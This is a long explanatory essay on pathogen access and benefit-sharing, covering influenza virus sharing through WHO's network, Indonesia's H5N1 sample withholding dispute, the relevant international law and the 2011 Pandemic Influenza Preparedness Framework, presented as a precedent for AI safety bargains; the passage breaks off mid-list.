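# Pathogen access and benefit-sharing as a model for trading AI safety cooperation for development gains

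## What is traded when countries share pathogens?

Pathogen sharing is the transfer of disease-causing microbes, or of data about them, from the country where they appear to laboratories elsewhere. Laboratories use them to detect outbreaks and make tests, medicines and vaccines, and need a continuous supply because pathogens keep changing. From the 1950s, countries sent influenza samples abroad informally and without conditions. In 2006–2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, and many countries have since asked for vaccines, money or technology in return.

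Such an exchange is called access and benefit-sharing (ABS). Whoever uses a country's genetic material owes that country, or a common pool, something in return. ABS is a form of issue linkage, which makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. A government that refuses to share virus samples until it is promised vaccines links disease surveillance to the supply of medicines, two matters that diplomats could negotiate separately.

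Governments and researchers are now discussing whether states would accept a similar exchange over artificial intelligence (AI), taking on safety obligations in return for a share of AI's gains. Pathogen sharing is a relevant precedent because states have already tried a broadly similar bargain there, over a danger that crosses borders.

### From a patient to a vaccine

Influenza samples travel through a network of laboratories under the World Health Organization (WHO). *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* (Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox, 2018) dates the network to 1952, when 25 countries already had some influenza surveillance. It was called the Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISN) until 2011, when WHO's members adopted a framework that ties some virus sharing to benefits and the network became the Global Influenza Surveillance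 and Response System (GISRS). Its base is made up of national influenza centres, which are laboratories that WHO recognises in each participating country. Specialised laboratories called WHO collaborating centres sit above them. A US government page archived in May 2009, *Global Monitoring*, lists 121 national institutions in 93 countries. There are now more than 160 national centres in 136 countries, and seven collaborating centres, according to *In Memoriam*, a 2026 obituary of the influenza scientist Nancy Cox.

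Samples come from patients with a flu-like illness or a severe respiratory infection. WHO's *Operational Guidance on Sharing Seasonal Influenza viruses* describes how the national centre tests the specimen for influenza and then tries to grow the virus. The centre sends only a selection abroad. Under the *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres* from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), it chooses among samples from the previous four to eight weeks, giving priority to viruses it cannot type, clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks.

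The patient gains almost nothing from the shipment, since a new vaccine takes at least six months and the illness will be over by then. The national centre can gain a great deal, including help identifying a virus it can't identify itself. In 1997, during a large outbreak of bird flu in poultry, the centre in Hong Kong received a specimen from a child with a fatal respiratory illness. Using its own reagents, it could tell that the virus was influenza A but not which subtype. It sent the virus to laboratories in the Netherlands, Atlanta, London and Memphis, and scientists abroad identified it as H5N1, a bird virus. Many national centres also receive test reagents, protocols and training through the network.

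Scientists at the collaborating centre test whether antibodies against the strains in the current vaccine still recognise the new virus. They also search its genes for mutations that may signal severe disease, spread between people or drug resistance. Twice a year WHO uses such findings to recommend strains for the next seasonal vaccine, which benefits every health ministry. The scientists gain too. Hay and McCauley (2018), in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*, link much of what researchers know about the virus to the free supply of samples, and call it a vital resource for research. In 1992 there were only four collaborating centres, in Atlanta, London, Memphis and Melbourne.

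A virus taken directly from a patient is rarely suitable for vaccine production. Manufacturers produce 89% of influenza vaccine in hens' eggs, and many wild strains grow poorly in them. Specialised laboratories therefore prepare a candidate vaccine virus, a version that provokes the right immune response and grows well. For a seasonal strain, they usually mix the new virus with a high-yielding one and keep offspring that carry the new strain's surface proteins.

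Deadly bird flu viruses need more work because they kill the eggs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes its method in *Making a Candidate Vaccine Virus (CVV) for a HPAI (Bird Flu) Virus*. Its scientists take the genes for the two main surface proteins, hemagglutinin and neuraminidase, and remove the stretch of the hemagglutinin gene that makes the virus lethal to birds. They combine the two genes with six from a human influenza virus that grows well in eggs. The new virus grows in cells for three days and then in eggs. After checking its genes and purity, the scientists test it in chickens and ferrets to confirm that it is mild. The process takes months, and the virus goes to vaccine makers only at the end.

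Even then the manufacturer may have to wait. Rockman and Laurie (2025), both of the vaccine company CSL Seqirus, give an example in *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations*. In 2017, WHO recommended A/Singapore/INFIMH-16-0019/2016, a strain named for its place and year of origin, for the southern hemisphere's 2018 vaccine. A candidate virus was ready, but its yield was too low for the company, so laboratories began again. A usable candidate appeared on WHO's list seven weeks after the recommendation. The vaccine needed both the original virus and the laboratory work that followed, which makes it hard to say how much of a vaccine's value a source country could claim.

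Before 2007, laboratories in WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISN) sent viruses to any institution that asked, provided it could handle them safely and complied with national rules. They tried to send recommended vaccine strains to all manufacturers at the same time and free of charge. The practice dated back at least to the 1968 pandemic, when WHO distributed the new virus to vaccine makers through centres in London and Atlanta. Companies therefore paid nothing for viruses that public laboratories had found, studied and adapted.

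The last gain goes to whoever receives the vaccine doses. Manufacturers make about 1.5 billion doses of seasonal vaccine a year. Ziegler and colleagues note that vaccine use rose mainly in industrialised countries in the decades when the network was growing. The people who benefit may also live far from where a virus was found. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, laboratories have prepared candidate vaccine viruses for A/Astrakhan/3212/2020, a human isolate that is named after a Russian city and closely resembles the H5N1 viruses now circulating in the United States. CBS News' *U.S. to make millions of bird flu vaccine doses this summer* reported that in June 2024 CSL Seqirus was preparing 4.8 million doses of H5N1 vaccine in North Carolina, from a stockpile that the US government had funded.

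### Two uses of one sample

Sharing a virus sample serves two purposes. One is risk assessment, or surveillance, which means finding out what the virus is, how it is changing and how dangerous it may be. The other is product development, which means making vaccines, drugs and tests.

Risk assessment is close to a public good. When a collaborating centre warns that a bird virus has begun to adapt to people, every government can act on the warning without leaving less of it for the others. A country with no vaccine can still watch for cases, isolate the sick and limit gatherings. The warning is worth more to a country with good hospitals and full stockpiles, but it has some value for every country, including the one that sent the sample.

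A dose of vaccine can go to only one person, even if it helps others by slowing the spread of the disease. Companies can sell doses, and in a pandemic there will be too few at first. Rockman and Laurie cite a projection of 4.1 to 8.3 billion doses within twelve months of a pandemic's start. The low end is about one dose for every two people alive. Governments with money sign contracts early, and others wait. Access to the virus itself was fairly equal under GISN, whose laboratories sent isolates or candidate vaccine viruses on request to China, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, among others. But a candidate virus is of little use to a country that cannot turn it into vaccine.

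This imbalance drew little attention while influenza was mostly a seasonal concern. After H5N1 re-emerged in 2003, governments had to consider for the first time making and stockpiling a vaccine before a pandemic began. Hay and McCauley describe how this led governments to examine whether a largely informal system that had run on trust was fair. The scrutiny came especially from countries that did not use seasonal vaccine and so got little tangible return for the viruses they supplied.

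The bargaining is dangerous because warning and vaccine production both depend on the same sample. GISN laboratories shared viruses with one another without restrictions, for analysis or for use as a vaccine strain. A country that withholds a sample to get better terms on vaccines therefore also delays the warning, for itself and everyone else.

Technology has made the development of products such as vaccines less dependent on physical samples of a pathogen. Sequence information is the order of the chemical letters in a pathogen's DNA or RNA. A laboratory can post it online in minutes, and another laboratory can build the genes from it. In April 2013, according to Live Science's *CDC Building New Bird Flu Vaccine*, CDC set out to build a vaccine virus against H7N9, a new bird flu in China, from its sequence instead of waiting for a sample. Hay and McCauley estimate that it takes a few weeks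 to produce a candidate vaccine virus. Some manufacturers now need only the sequence, because they make the surface protein without growing influenza virus.

Public sequence data weakens a country whose bargaining power rests on physical samples. In *Sharing Pathogen Sequence Data for Global Scientific Research under the Nagoya Protocol*, Reichman, Ribeiro and colleagues recount a case from the advocacy group Third World Network. The company Regeneron made an Ebola treatment using the sequence of a virus collected in Guinea in 2014. It downloaded the sequence from a public database, where a German institute had posted it. Because Regeneron never requested a sample from the institute, it never signed the transfer agreement that would have obliged it to negotiate over benefits.

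### The law on samples and the law on outbreaks

The legal ideas in this dispute come mostly from environmental law. Scientists from rich countries had long collected plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries without asking permission, and companies turned some of these samples into private products. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties, was a response to that practice. Strobeyko (2026), in *When science meets sovereignty*, also links the convention to decolonisation, when newly independent states claimed permanent sovereignty over their natural resources.

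Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*, national governments have the authority to decide who may use the genetic resources on their territory. A user must first get the providing country's permission (prior informed consent), unless that country has waived the requirement. The user and provider must also negotiate the conditions of use, including how they will divide any benefits (mutually agreed terms). Article 15 also asks states to make access easier for environmentally sound uses.

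It was debatable whether any of this should apply to viruses. The treaty's definition of genetic material covers anything "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin containing functional units of heredity", which on a plain reading includes influenza. But Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021) explain in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines* that ABS began as a way to pay for conservation, by giving countries a financial reason to preserve what they might otherwise exploit. That purpose fits viruses less well, since nobody wants to conserve H5N1. They write that this objection eventually gave way to a recognition that pathogens are sovereign genetic resources too.

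In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Nagoya Protocol, which came into force in 2014. It mainly added enforcement abroad. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2018), a set of questions and answers that the convention's secretariat wrote with WHO and other agencies, explains that a country's published permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate that the user obtained consent and agreed terms. Each party must also set up at least one checkpoint to monitor how researchers and companies use genetic resources.

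The protocol regulates access for "utilization", which means research and development on the genetic or biochemical composition of the material. Designing a vaccine plainly qualifies. Testing a swab to identify a patient's infection looks more like diagnosis than utilization, and sequencing a new virus to judge its danger falls somewhere between the two. In 2018 the parties had still not decided how to treat sequence information itself.

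Article 8 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* requires parties to give "due regard" to health emergencies when they write their rules. They may, but need not, consider fast access to genetic material together with fast sharing of benefits, including affordable treatments. Some laboratories have warned that a different procedure in every country could slow both risk assessment and vaccine work.

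WHO's own treaty for outbreaks is the International Health Regulations (2005). States must report "public health information" about serious events to WHO and notify it of every human infection with a novel influenza virus. Reichman and colleagues read the duty to share critical information as arguably covering sequence information. But Eccleston-Turner and Rourke point out that the regulations do not specify that countries should share virus samples, so a government could report its cases on time and still keep the specimens.

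Eccleston-Turner and Rourke would rather not fill that gap with a trade. They think ABS joins two problems, researchers' need for samples and the shortage of vaccines in poorer countries, and solves neither. They also think it gives provider and user opposing incentives and makes medicine something a country must trade virus samples for. They would build an open pool of pathogen samples and a separate system for distributing vaccines by right. But Strobeyko observes that a state may be reluctant to hand over a sample for a vaccine it cannot afford. Until a separate system exists, a government that shares freely can rely only on the goodwill of others, and Indonesia had decided by early 2007 that goodwill was not enough.

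## Why did Indonesia stop sharing H5N1 samples, and what did it gain?

Indonesia identified its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005 and soon had more than any other country. WHO counted 20 cases in 2005, 55 in 2006 and 41 in 2007, according to Raveché's *International public health diplomacy and the global surveillance of avian influenza*. Of these 116 patients, 94 died, a fatality rate of 81%. In Viet Nam, which had the second most cases, the rate was 47%. Scientists could not explain the difference, and the true rates are unknown because health services miss some cases.

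The Indonesian cases were also becoming harder to trace to birds. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, notes that in 18% of them it was unclear whether the patient had been in contact with sick or dead poultry, so the virus might have begun to spread between people. In May 2006 eight blood relatives fell ill, seven of them with confirmed infections, and seven died. Many observers thought this could be the start of a pandemic. Rourke argues that these trends made Indonesia's samples far more valuable abroad, because the next pandemic strain now seemed likely to emerge in Indonesia.

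### Credit, patents and an Australian vaccine

At first Indonesia sent all its specimens to two laboratories in WHO's network, at CDC and at Hong Kong University. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008), co-written by the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, gives the government's version of what went wrong. *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), a summary of that article by the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP News, traces the dispute to April 2006. Foreign scientists had begun to present analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without Indonesia's permission or knowledge. Others offered Indonesian experts co-authorship only when a manuscript was nearly finished.

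Both habits conflicted with WHO's March 2005 guidance. Under it, WHO's reference laboratories were to seek the source country's permission to publish results or co-author papers, and were not to pass viruses outside their network without that country's permission.

After the family cluster in May 2006, critics abroad complained that Indonesia had released its genetic data only to a small circle of researchers. The government thought the complaint unfair. It had its sequences placed in GenBank, a public database, but stopped sending specimens abroad to confirm cases. It still sent samples for risk assessment and for preparing vaccine viruses.

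In late 2006, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to base an H5N1 vaccine on a virus Indonesia had given to WHO's network. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of trade campaigners, names the company as CSL, citing a *Jakarta Post* interview with one of the officials in charge. WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the source countries' consent. Indonesia now had evidence for a general complaint that companies in richer countries turned viruses given away by poorer countries into products the poorer countries could not afford.

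The charge that laboratories broke WHO's own rules has some substance. *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (Gerhardsen, 2007) reports that a WHO spokesperson said in March 2007 that samples had been free to any company that wanted to develop a vaccine. The US company Baxter said it had obtained a Vietnamese H5N1 strain from WHO's system at no cost. This open supply is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring permission for each transfer outside the network. WHO later took the 2005 guidance off its website, and it declined to comment specifically on the Indonesian article.

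Rourke dates Supari's announcement that Indonesia would stop sharing samples to December 2006. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) also puts the decision at the end of that year. Sedyaningsih and colleagues give January 2007, and later accounts usually give 2007. The dates are compatible if the minister announced the policy in December and shipments stopped in January.

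Other countries had held viruses back before Indonesia did. Rourke lists earlier disputes, including Japanese complaints in 2004 about delays in getting South Korean influenza samples. China had also stopped sharing influenza viruses and resumed shortly after Margaret Chan's appointment as WHO's director-general in 2006. These disputes often concerned scientific credit. According to WHO's spokesperson, Indonesia was the first developing country to ask for access to a vaccine before it would submit samples.

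### A year of agreements that did not hold

Indonesia first looked for a vaccine outside WHO. In February 2007 it signed a memorandum with Baxter about developing and producing one for the Indonesian market. Baxter told Gerhardsen that the memorandum was not a contract and gave the company no exclusive right to the virus. Baxter had received no samples by early March, and it had encouraged Indonesia to share them with WHO as well.

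On 16 February the health ministry and WHO issued a joint statement in which Supari agreed to resume sharing, but by 7 March WHO had received no samples. According to Irwin (2010), in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*, WHO offered at a second round of talks in Jakarta at the end of March to help poorer countries produce vaccine, explore stockpiles, and buy any share of output that companies set aside. It also offered to rewrite its laboratories' terms of reference to make clear who could receive a virus, including companies. Supari again agreed to resume sharing. Indonesia then hosted a meeting of 33 countries that adopted the Jakarta Declaration, which called for virus sharing on transparent, fair and equitable terms.

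The dispute moved to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, in May. *WHO moves closer to guidelines on avian flu sharing access* (Gerhardsen, 2007) reports that delegates spent six days in closed drafting sessions. They considered an earlier WHO draft on good practice in sharing samples, a US proposal on how to share viruses, and a proposal by developing countries, led by Indonesia, on access to vaccines.

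On 23 May the assembly adopted resolution WHA60.28, whose text is in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008). Governments urged one another to keep sharing viruses promptly, and gave the director-general most of the work on benefits. She was to set up an international stockpile of vaccine for H5N1 or other potentially pandemic influenza viruses, draw up rules for distributing pandemic vaccine fairly and at affordable prices, and commission a report on patents. A working group with members from 24 countries would draft standard terms for sharing viruses.

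The preamble included both sides' legal positions, reaffirming states' duties under the International Health Regulations and recognising their sovereign right over their biological resources. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO has draft agreement virus sharing dispute* (2007), the draft defined neither "timely sharing" of viruses nor fair distribution of vaccines. Assembly resolutions also do not bind states.

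The working group met in Singapore that summer and failed to agree on the standard terms. In August Indonesian officials said they would keep withholding samples until a formal system guaranteed equitable access to vaccines. In September they sent WHO some samples linked to two fatal cases in Bali but did not change their position. Delegations from about 100 states met in Geneva in November. It was the fifth large meeting on the subject that year, according to *Improvements in Flu Surveillance Network Goal of Geneva Meeting* (Pellerin, 2007).

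The interim statement from the Geneva meeting acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and said the system was not fair enough. WHO was to track every shared H5N1 virus and appoint an advisory group to monitor the network. Governments agreed to share viruses while they negotiated, but only "consistent with national laws and regulations", which left Indonesia free to refuse. At the same meeting, Indonesia insisted on a transfer agreement for each sample it sent abroad, limiting use to diagnosis unless it gave permission for commercial work.

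Indonesia still shared a few samples. Raveché records that it sent 12 in early 2008, after assurances that WHO would recognise its rights to any resulting vaccine. In May 2008 the government began to release gene sequences through GISAID, a new database whose users agree to consult whoever supplied the data before publishing or making intellectual property agreements. Irwin found that Indonesia shared no samples with WHO's network in 2009. That October Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, lead author of the 2008 article, became health minister. According to the Taipei Times, she told reporters that sharing would depend on the outcome of the talks on a transfer agreement.

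### Could Indonesia lawfully refuse?

Indonesia's case started from the lack of any rule requiring it to share samples. No treaty governed WHO's influenza network. The health regulations in force in 2006 dated from 1969, did not cover influenza, and did not require countries to share samples even for the diseases they did cover. Long practice can become binding custom in international law, but only if states follow it because they believe the law obliges them to. Fidler thinks this belief would be difficult to show for a network that had run with little reference to law. Without a duty to share, the samples fell under the ordinary principle that a state controls the resources on its territory.

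Indonesia applied the Convention on Biological Diversity's rules on consent and agreed terms to its viruses. It concluded that nobody could use them without its permission and that it was owed a share of the benefits from their use.

Fidler's main objection is that the treaty's purpose does not fit a disease. Its drafters wanted to protect resources that communities had cultivated, studied and used, and to stop outsiders from profiting unfairly from that effort. Indonesians had not cultivated H5N1; it had spread into the country, and the government wanted to get rid of it. The treaty's parties had also discussed bird flu as a threat to wildlife and stressed the importance of surveillance.

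Irwin adds that ownership would be hard to settle in practice. Wild birds carry influenza over many borders, and a traveller already infected with a seasonal strain could catch H5N1 abroad. If the two viruses mixed, it would be unclear which country owned the result.

These objections weaken Indonesia's claim to benefits more than its right to refuse. If the biodiversity treaty does not cover viruses, Indonesia cannot rely on the treaty's rule that users must agree terms with it. But it can still appeal to the ordinary principle of sovereignty, and its critics still have to identify a duty to share.

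The United States and WHO argued that the International Health Regulations (2005), which require countries to report "public health information", also required them to share virus samples. Their supporters reasoned that WHO cannot judge the danger of a new influenza virus without examining it, so a good-faith reading of the duty to report must include samples. They could also cite a 2006 World Health Assembly resolution urging governments to send both information and "relevant biological materials" on dangerous influenza strains. The U.S. delegation's *U.S. Statement on Pandemic-Influenza Preparedness* (2007) declared that withholding viruses "will violate" the regulations. Chan told the assembly that countries that did not share viruses would "fail" the regulations.

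The regulations came into force only on 15 June 2007, months after Indonesia had stopped sharing samples. Fidler describes a possible argument that Indonesia was obliged to share them anyway. A state that has agreed to a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and Indonesia had let the December 2006 deadline for objections pass. But this argument works only if withholding samples defeats the treaty's purpose, and that was disputed.

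The wording also favours Indonesia. The information that the regulations require states to supply includes laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths, but not specimens. A separate article on transport refers to "biological substances", which suggests that the negotiators distinguished these from information. An earlier draft required states to hand over "materials and samples", but only after a suspected deliberate release, and the negotiators dropped this requirement. Even the 2006 resolution mentions information and biological materials separately. Sedyaningsih and colleagues relied on this literal reading.

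The American position had another gap. The argument for a duty to share, as Fidler develops it, covers only risk assessment and leaves states free to bargain over the use of a virus in vaccines. But the US delegation said countries must keep sharing viruses for response activities, which it understood to include vaccine development and production. Indonesia wanted something in return for that use.

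No court or arbitrator settled the question. Irwin reports that neither WHO's secretariat nor its members wanted to use the new regulations for the first time to punish a member. The regulations also had only a weak dispute procedure. Garrett and Fidler warned in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007) that threatened countries might turn to the United Nations Security Council. Irwin thought this very unlikely, partly because China, a permanent member, objected to using disease as grounds for interfering in a state's affairs.

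Rourke traces the term "viral sovereignty" to opponents of Indonesia's claim, the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the writer Laurie Garrett, who used it in an August 2008 opinion article. In the Project Syndicate version, *When sovereignty risks global health*, they called the idea "dangerous and morally reprehensible". Garrett's tone had changed since her article with Fidler nine months earlier, which found legitimate issues on both sides. In a reply, *The responsible virus and sharing benefits*, the former Indonesian ambassador Wibisono (2008) called the piece "rather astonishing".

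### Did Indonesia want money or vaccine?

Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, visited Jakarta in April 2008 and left convinced that Indonesia wanted royalties or some other payment. He reduced Supari's position to "share samples, get paid" on his blog, the Taipei Times reported. He feared that any payment would encourage other countries with unusual viruses to demand payment too, until vaccine makers could no longer get the viruses they needed.

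Supari's adviser Widjaja Lukito denied the charge. He said Indonesia wanted a way to make pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, and suggested a trust financed by governments, manufacturers and individuals. Other possibilities were bulk purchasing and prices based on what each country could afford. Supari presented the issue as one of justice. NYSEAN's *Indonesia Has Vaccine Capacity but Needs More Support* quotes her as telling *TIME* in 2007 that unequal access to vaccines was "more dangerous than a pandemic".

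The record supports Lukito better than Leavitt. Indonesia reportedly demanded prior approval of any vaccine made from its viruses and a discount for countries where H5N1 was endemic. It sought equipment and technical help from Baxter. But some Indonesians had thought about royalties. Sangkot Marzuki of the Indonesian Academy of Sciences said the academy had considered keeping its data and earning money from the intellectual property, but had given in to international pressure and "basic human interests".

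Leavitt and Lukito also disagreed less about the facts than it seemed. Leavitt objected to linking samples to payment "in any form", and a discounted vaccine is worth money to the government that buys it. He would therefore have had reason to oppose Indonesia's proposal even if he had accepted Lukito's description of it.

### What the refusal brought, and what it did not

Indonesia's clearest gain was the negotiation. Experts had pointed out the shortage of pandemic vaccine for poorer countries well before 2006, but Fidler credits Indonesia's refusal with changing the politics. Developing countries' draft for the 2007 assembly tied virus sharing to vaccines and technology, and Third World Network notes that the final resolution's title linked the two. By November 2007 governments had accepted in writing that the existing system was unfair. In May 2008 Supari claimed the support of 112 other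 Non-Aligned Movement countries, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia claims wide support for virus-sharing stance* (2008).

Indonesia also won a decision to create a stockpile, and WHO began work on a system to trace viruses. Indonesia received money for vaccine production too, though it is less certain that this resulted from its refusal to share samples. In April 2007 WHO announced grants totalling $18 million, an average of $3 million a country, to help Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Thailand and Viet Nam make their own vaccine. The United States and Japan funded the grants. Raveché presents them as an incentive for Indonesia to resume sharing. Fidler calls them an independent effort, and WHO had already published a plan in 2006 to expand vaccine production.

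Indonesia did not get the assured supply of vaccine it had asked for. The resolution set aside no doses for countries that supplied viruses. The stockpile was for "countries in need", and the director-general had to find voluntary contributors. No company or government accepted an obligation to provide vaccine in exchange for a sample.

Even willing governments would have struggled to give such a guarantee. Garrett and Fidler put the world's output of influenza vaccine at 250 to 300 million doses in a typical year, most of it for people in developed countries. They proposed a stockpile of more than 500 million doses in Hong Kong, with rich countries and the larger Asian economies committing in advance to buy them. That was considerably more than the world produced in a year, so sharing vaccine more fairly would also have required new factories.

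### The cost to surveillance

Indonesia had nearly half of the world's confirmed human H5N1 cases in 2006 and 2007 (96 of 198). When it stopped sharing samples, WHO's laboratories lost their regular supply of viruses from the country.

Little of what Indonesia did send was useful. In August 2007 David Heymann, WHO's assistant director-general for communicable diseases, said that the country had sent three specimens since May. WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007) reported his explanation that the laboratory could not use them because tests had found genetic fragments but no live virus. The Bali samples followed in September, and the 12 others early the next year.

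Indonesia did not stop sharing all information about H5N1. Its laboratories went on confirming human cases, and the government kept reporting them, although Irwin says that it tended to release the notifications in batches. The sequences it released from May 2008 helped researchers, but CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008) reported concern that actual viruses would have been better. Irwin notes that scientists can predict only so much about a virus's evolution from its sequence.

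The dispute also helped close a US Navy medical research unit that had operated in Jakarta since 1970. The unit was one of the few laboratories in the world able to do the genetic analysis that identified H5N1 early in the epidemic. Its agreement with the Indonesian government expired in 2006. Talks on renewal failed over the terms for transferring samples, and Indonesia banned the unit in spring 2008.

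These losses of access are well documented, but their effect on health is not. Heymann said that Indonesia was putting "the public health security of the whole world at risk", and Fidler wrote that the refusal threatened global surveillance and efforts to improve diagnostic tests. Neither pointed to a dangerous mutation that laboratories had missed or a vaccine virus that had arrived late. The gap in surveillance would have mattered most if H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people, which did not happen in those years.

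It is also hard to know what full cooperation would have revealed. More than 400 Indonesian districts ran their own health services, and many could not monitor disease properly. Doctors could easily mistake early H5N1 for other respiratory illnesses common in the same areas. Some viruses would never have reached WHO's laboratories even if the government had sent every sample it had.

### Voluntary promises in the 2009 pandemic

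In the spring of 2009, while governments were still negotiating over H5N1, a new strain of H1N1 caused the next influenza pandemic. The talks that May ended without agreement on benefits. Developing countries wanted a binding contract requiring anyone who received a virus to give something in return, and developed countries did not. At least one news report suggested that richer governments feared losing their freedom to order vaccine in advance.

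Developed countries used that freedom at once. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler 2010) describes how they placed large advance orders and bought almost all the vaccine companies could make. Countries with H1N1 cases had shared their viruses without asking for anything in return, as Indonesia's supporters had done with their samples throughout the dispute. WHO therefore had little besides appeals to fairness to bargain with when it asked manufacturers and rich governments for vaccine.

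Some did promise donations. The French company Sanofi-Aventis pledged vaccine in June, and on 17 September the United States promised WHO 10% of the vaccine it was buying. By then donors had less reason to hold on to their vaccine. Trials had unexpectedly shown that one dose was enough for an adult, which doubled the number of people each order could protect, and evidence from both hemispheres suggested the disease was mild. The donors kept enough to cover their own populations.

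When production fell behind, the promises did not hold. On 28 October the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that the country would donate nothing until all Americans at risk had access to the vaccine. Canada, which had shortages of its own, had not joined the donors. The manufacturers' first pledges had no fixed delivery dates, so their doses might arrive too late to do much good. Fidler's account, published in May 2010, records the pledges but not how many doses were delivered or when. He describes supplies for the developing world as limited even with the donations.

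Rich countries did not trust one another to supply vaccine either. Canada gave its contract to a Canadian company because it feared that other governments would restrict exports in a shortage. Australia told CSL, the company at the centre of Indonesia's complaint, to meet Australian needs before it shipped vaccine to the United States. Even a wealthy country with an advance contract could therefore be left waiting for doses if the manufacturer was abroad.

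Fidler expected governments to share even less of their vaccine if a virus were deadlier, and he saw no way to negotiate a better system. Within a year, WHO's members had negotiated one, the influenza framework they adopted in 2011.

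## How does the 2011 influenza framework tie virus sharing to benefits?

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework) on 24 May 2011. Countries send potentially pandemic influenza viruses to WHO's laboratory network, GISRS. Companies that want the viruses sign contracts promising to give WHO vaccine, medicines, licences or other help. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) aims to put virus sharing and benefits "on an equal footing".

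### A resolution backed by contracts

The Framework does not bind governments. The assembly adopted it under the article of WHO's constitution on recommendations, and the resolution only "urges" members to carry it out. Under the Framework, governments "should" quickly send viruses from all human cases, "as feasible". Its principles also repeat that states have a sovereign right over their biological resources. A government that withheld samples after 2011 would break a commitment WHO's members had made by consensus, but the Framework would give nobody a legal claim against that government.

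The Framework binds companies through contracts they sign, because an assembly resolution cannot bind them. Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues (2022), in *What are the options?*, explain that it relies on two standard material transfer agreements (SMTAs), which are pre-written contracts for the supply of virus samples. SMTA1 covers transfers between laboratories inside GISRS. SMTA2 covers transfers from GISRS to anyone outside it, including vaccine makers.

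The contracts also cover the consent that the Convention on Biological Diversity requires. A country that sends a virus to GISRS consents in advance to its onward transfer and use under the two SMTAs, so a vaccine maker does not have to negotiate with each country. The Nagoya Protocol allows specialised agreements to replace its own procedures, and Rizk and colleagues note that European Union law recognises the PIP Framework as one.

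In return, the source country gives up bargaining individually for benefits. Companies owe their benefits to WHO, which distributes them according to public health risk and need. Developing countries have priority, particularly those with cases and no vaccine production. But a country that supplies the virus for a vaccine has no claim to a fixed number of doses. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, points out that the SMTAs create no direct agreement between the countries that provide viruses and the companies that receive them. The source country therefore has no contract to enforce if a company breaks its promise.

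### Which viruses and data it covers

The Framework applies to "influenza viruses with human pandemic potential". WHO defines these as viruses that have infected people and whose hemagglutinin, a surface protein, differs from that of seasonal strains. The Framework therefore covers H5N1 but not seasonal influenza or any other pathogen, even one present in a specimen that a country has shared under the Framework.

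The two SMTAs govern physical material, including patient specimens, viruses grown from them, the candidate vaccine viruses that GISRS laboratories prepare, RNA extracted from a virus, and DNA copies that cover at least one whole gene. They do not cover sequence information, so a file listing a virus's genetic sequence does not carry the conditions attached to its RNA. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on access to pathogens, also notes that sequence data fall outside the route that materials must follow.

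Governments left this gap open because they disagreed about how to handle sequence data. The Framework says that laboratories should share sequences quickly with the source laboratory and within GISRS. It notes that public databases are increasingly used and that some countries consider publication sensitive. Members then asked WHO's director-general to consult advisers on how to resolve this.

Another exception protects surveillance. Samples that laboratories share only for non-commercial public health work, such as diagnosis, do not count as material under the Framework. The exception does not cover passing them on for other purposes. It partly separates the two uses of a sample, since a laboratory can assess a virus's danger without first settling who will get vaccine. But a government can still withhold the sample itself.

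### The contract between laboratories

Laboratories accept SMTA1 when they accept WHO's terms for joining GISRS, and normally don't have to sign anything else. The sender agrees that a virus may go to any other GISRS laboratory on the same terms, and to any organization outside GISRS that has signed an SMTA2. The sending and receiving laboratories must both record their shipments and follow safety rules.

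Several of the terms correspond to Indonesia's complaints about credit and patents. A laboratory that receives a virus "shall" actively seek to involve scientists from the laboratory the virus came from, especially those in developing countries, and engage them in preparing papers. It must also acknowledge their contribution. The rule on patents is weaker, since it provides only that neither laboratory "should" seek intellectual property rights over the material. Rights that existed before the Framework's adoption are unaffected.

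SMTA1 does not stop companies from patenting their products. In *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Geneva Graduate Institute, Adam Strobeyko compared signed contracts and found that SMTA2s generally leave recipients free to seek patents. A company may therefore own the rights to a vaccine based on another country's virus, as long as it provides the benefits it promised.

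If two laboratories disagree, they negotiate first and may then take the dispute to the director-general, who can recommend a solution. After a serious breach, the director-general may suspend or revoke a laboratory's WHO status, which would remove it from the network. SMTA1 ran until the end of 2021 and was to renew automatically until the end of 2031 unless the assembly decided otherwise.

### What outside recipients promise

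SMTA2 is a contract between WHO and a recipient outside the network. What the recipient owes depends on what it makes. A manufacturer of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two of six options:

- donate at least 10% of its real-time pandemic vaccine production to WHO;
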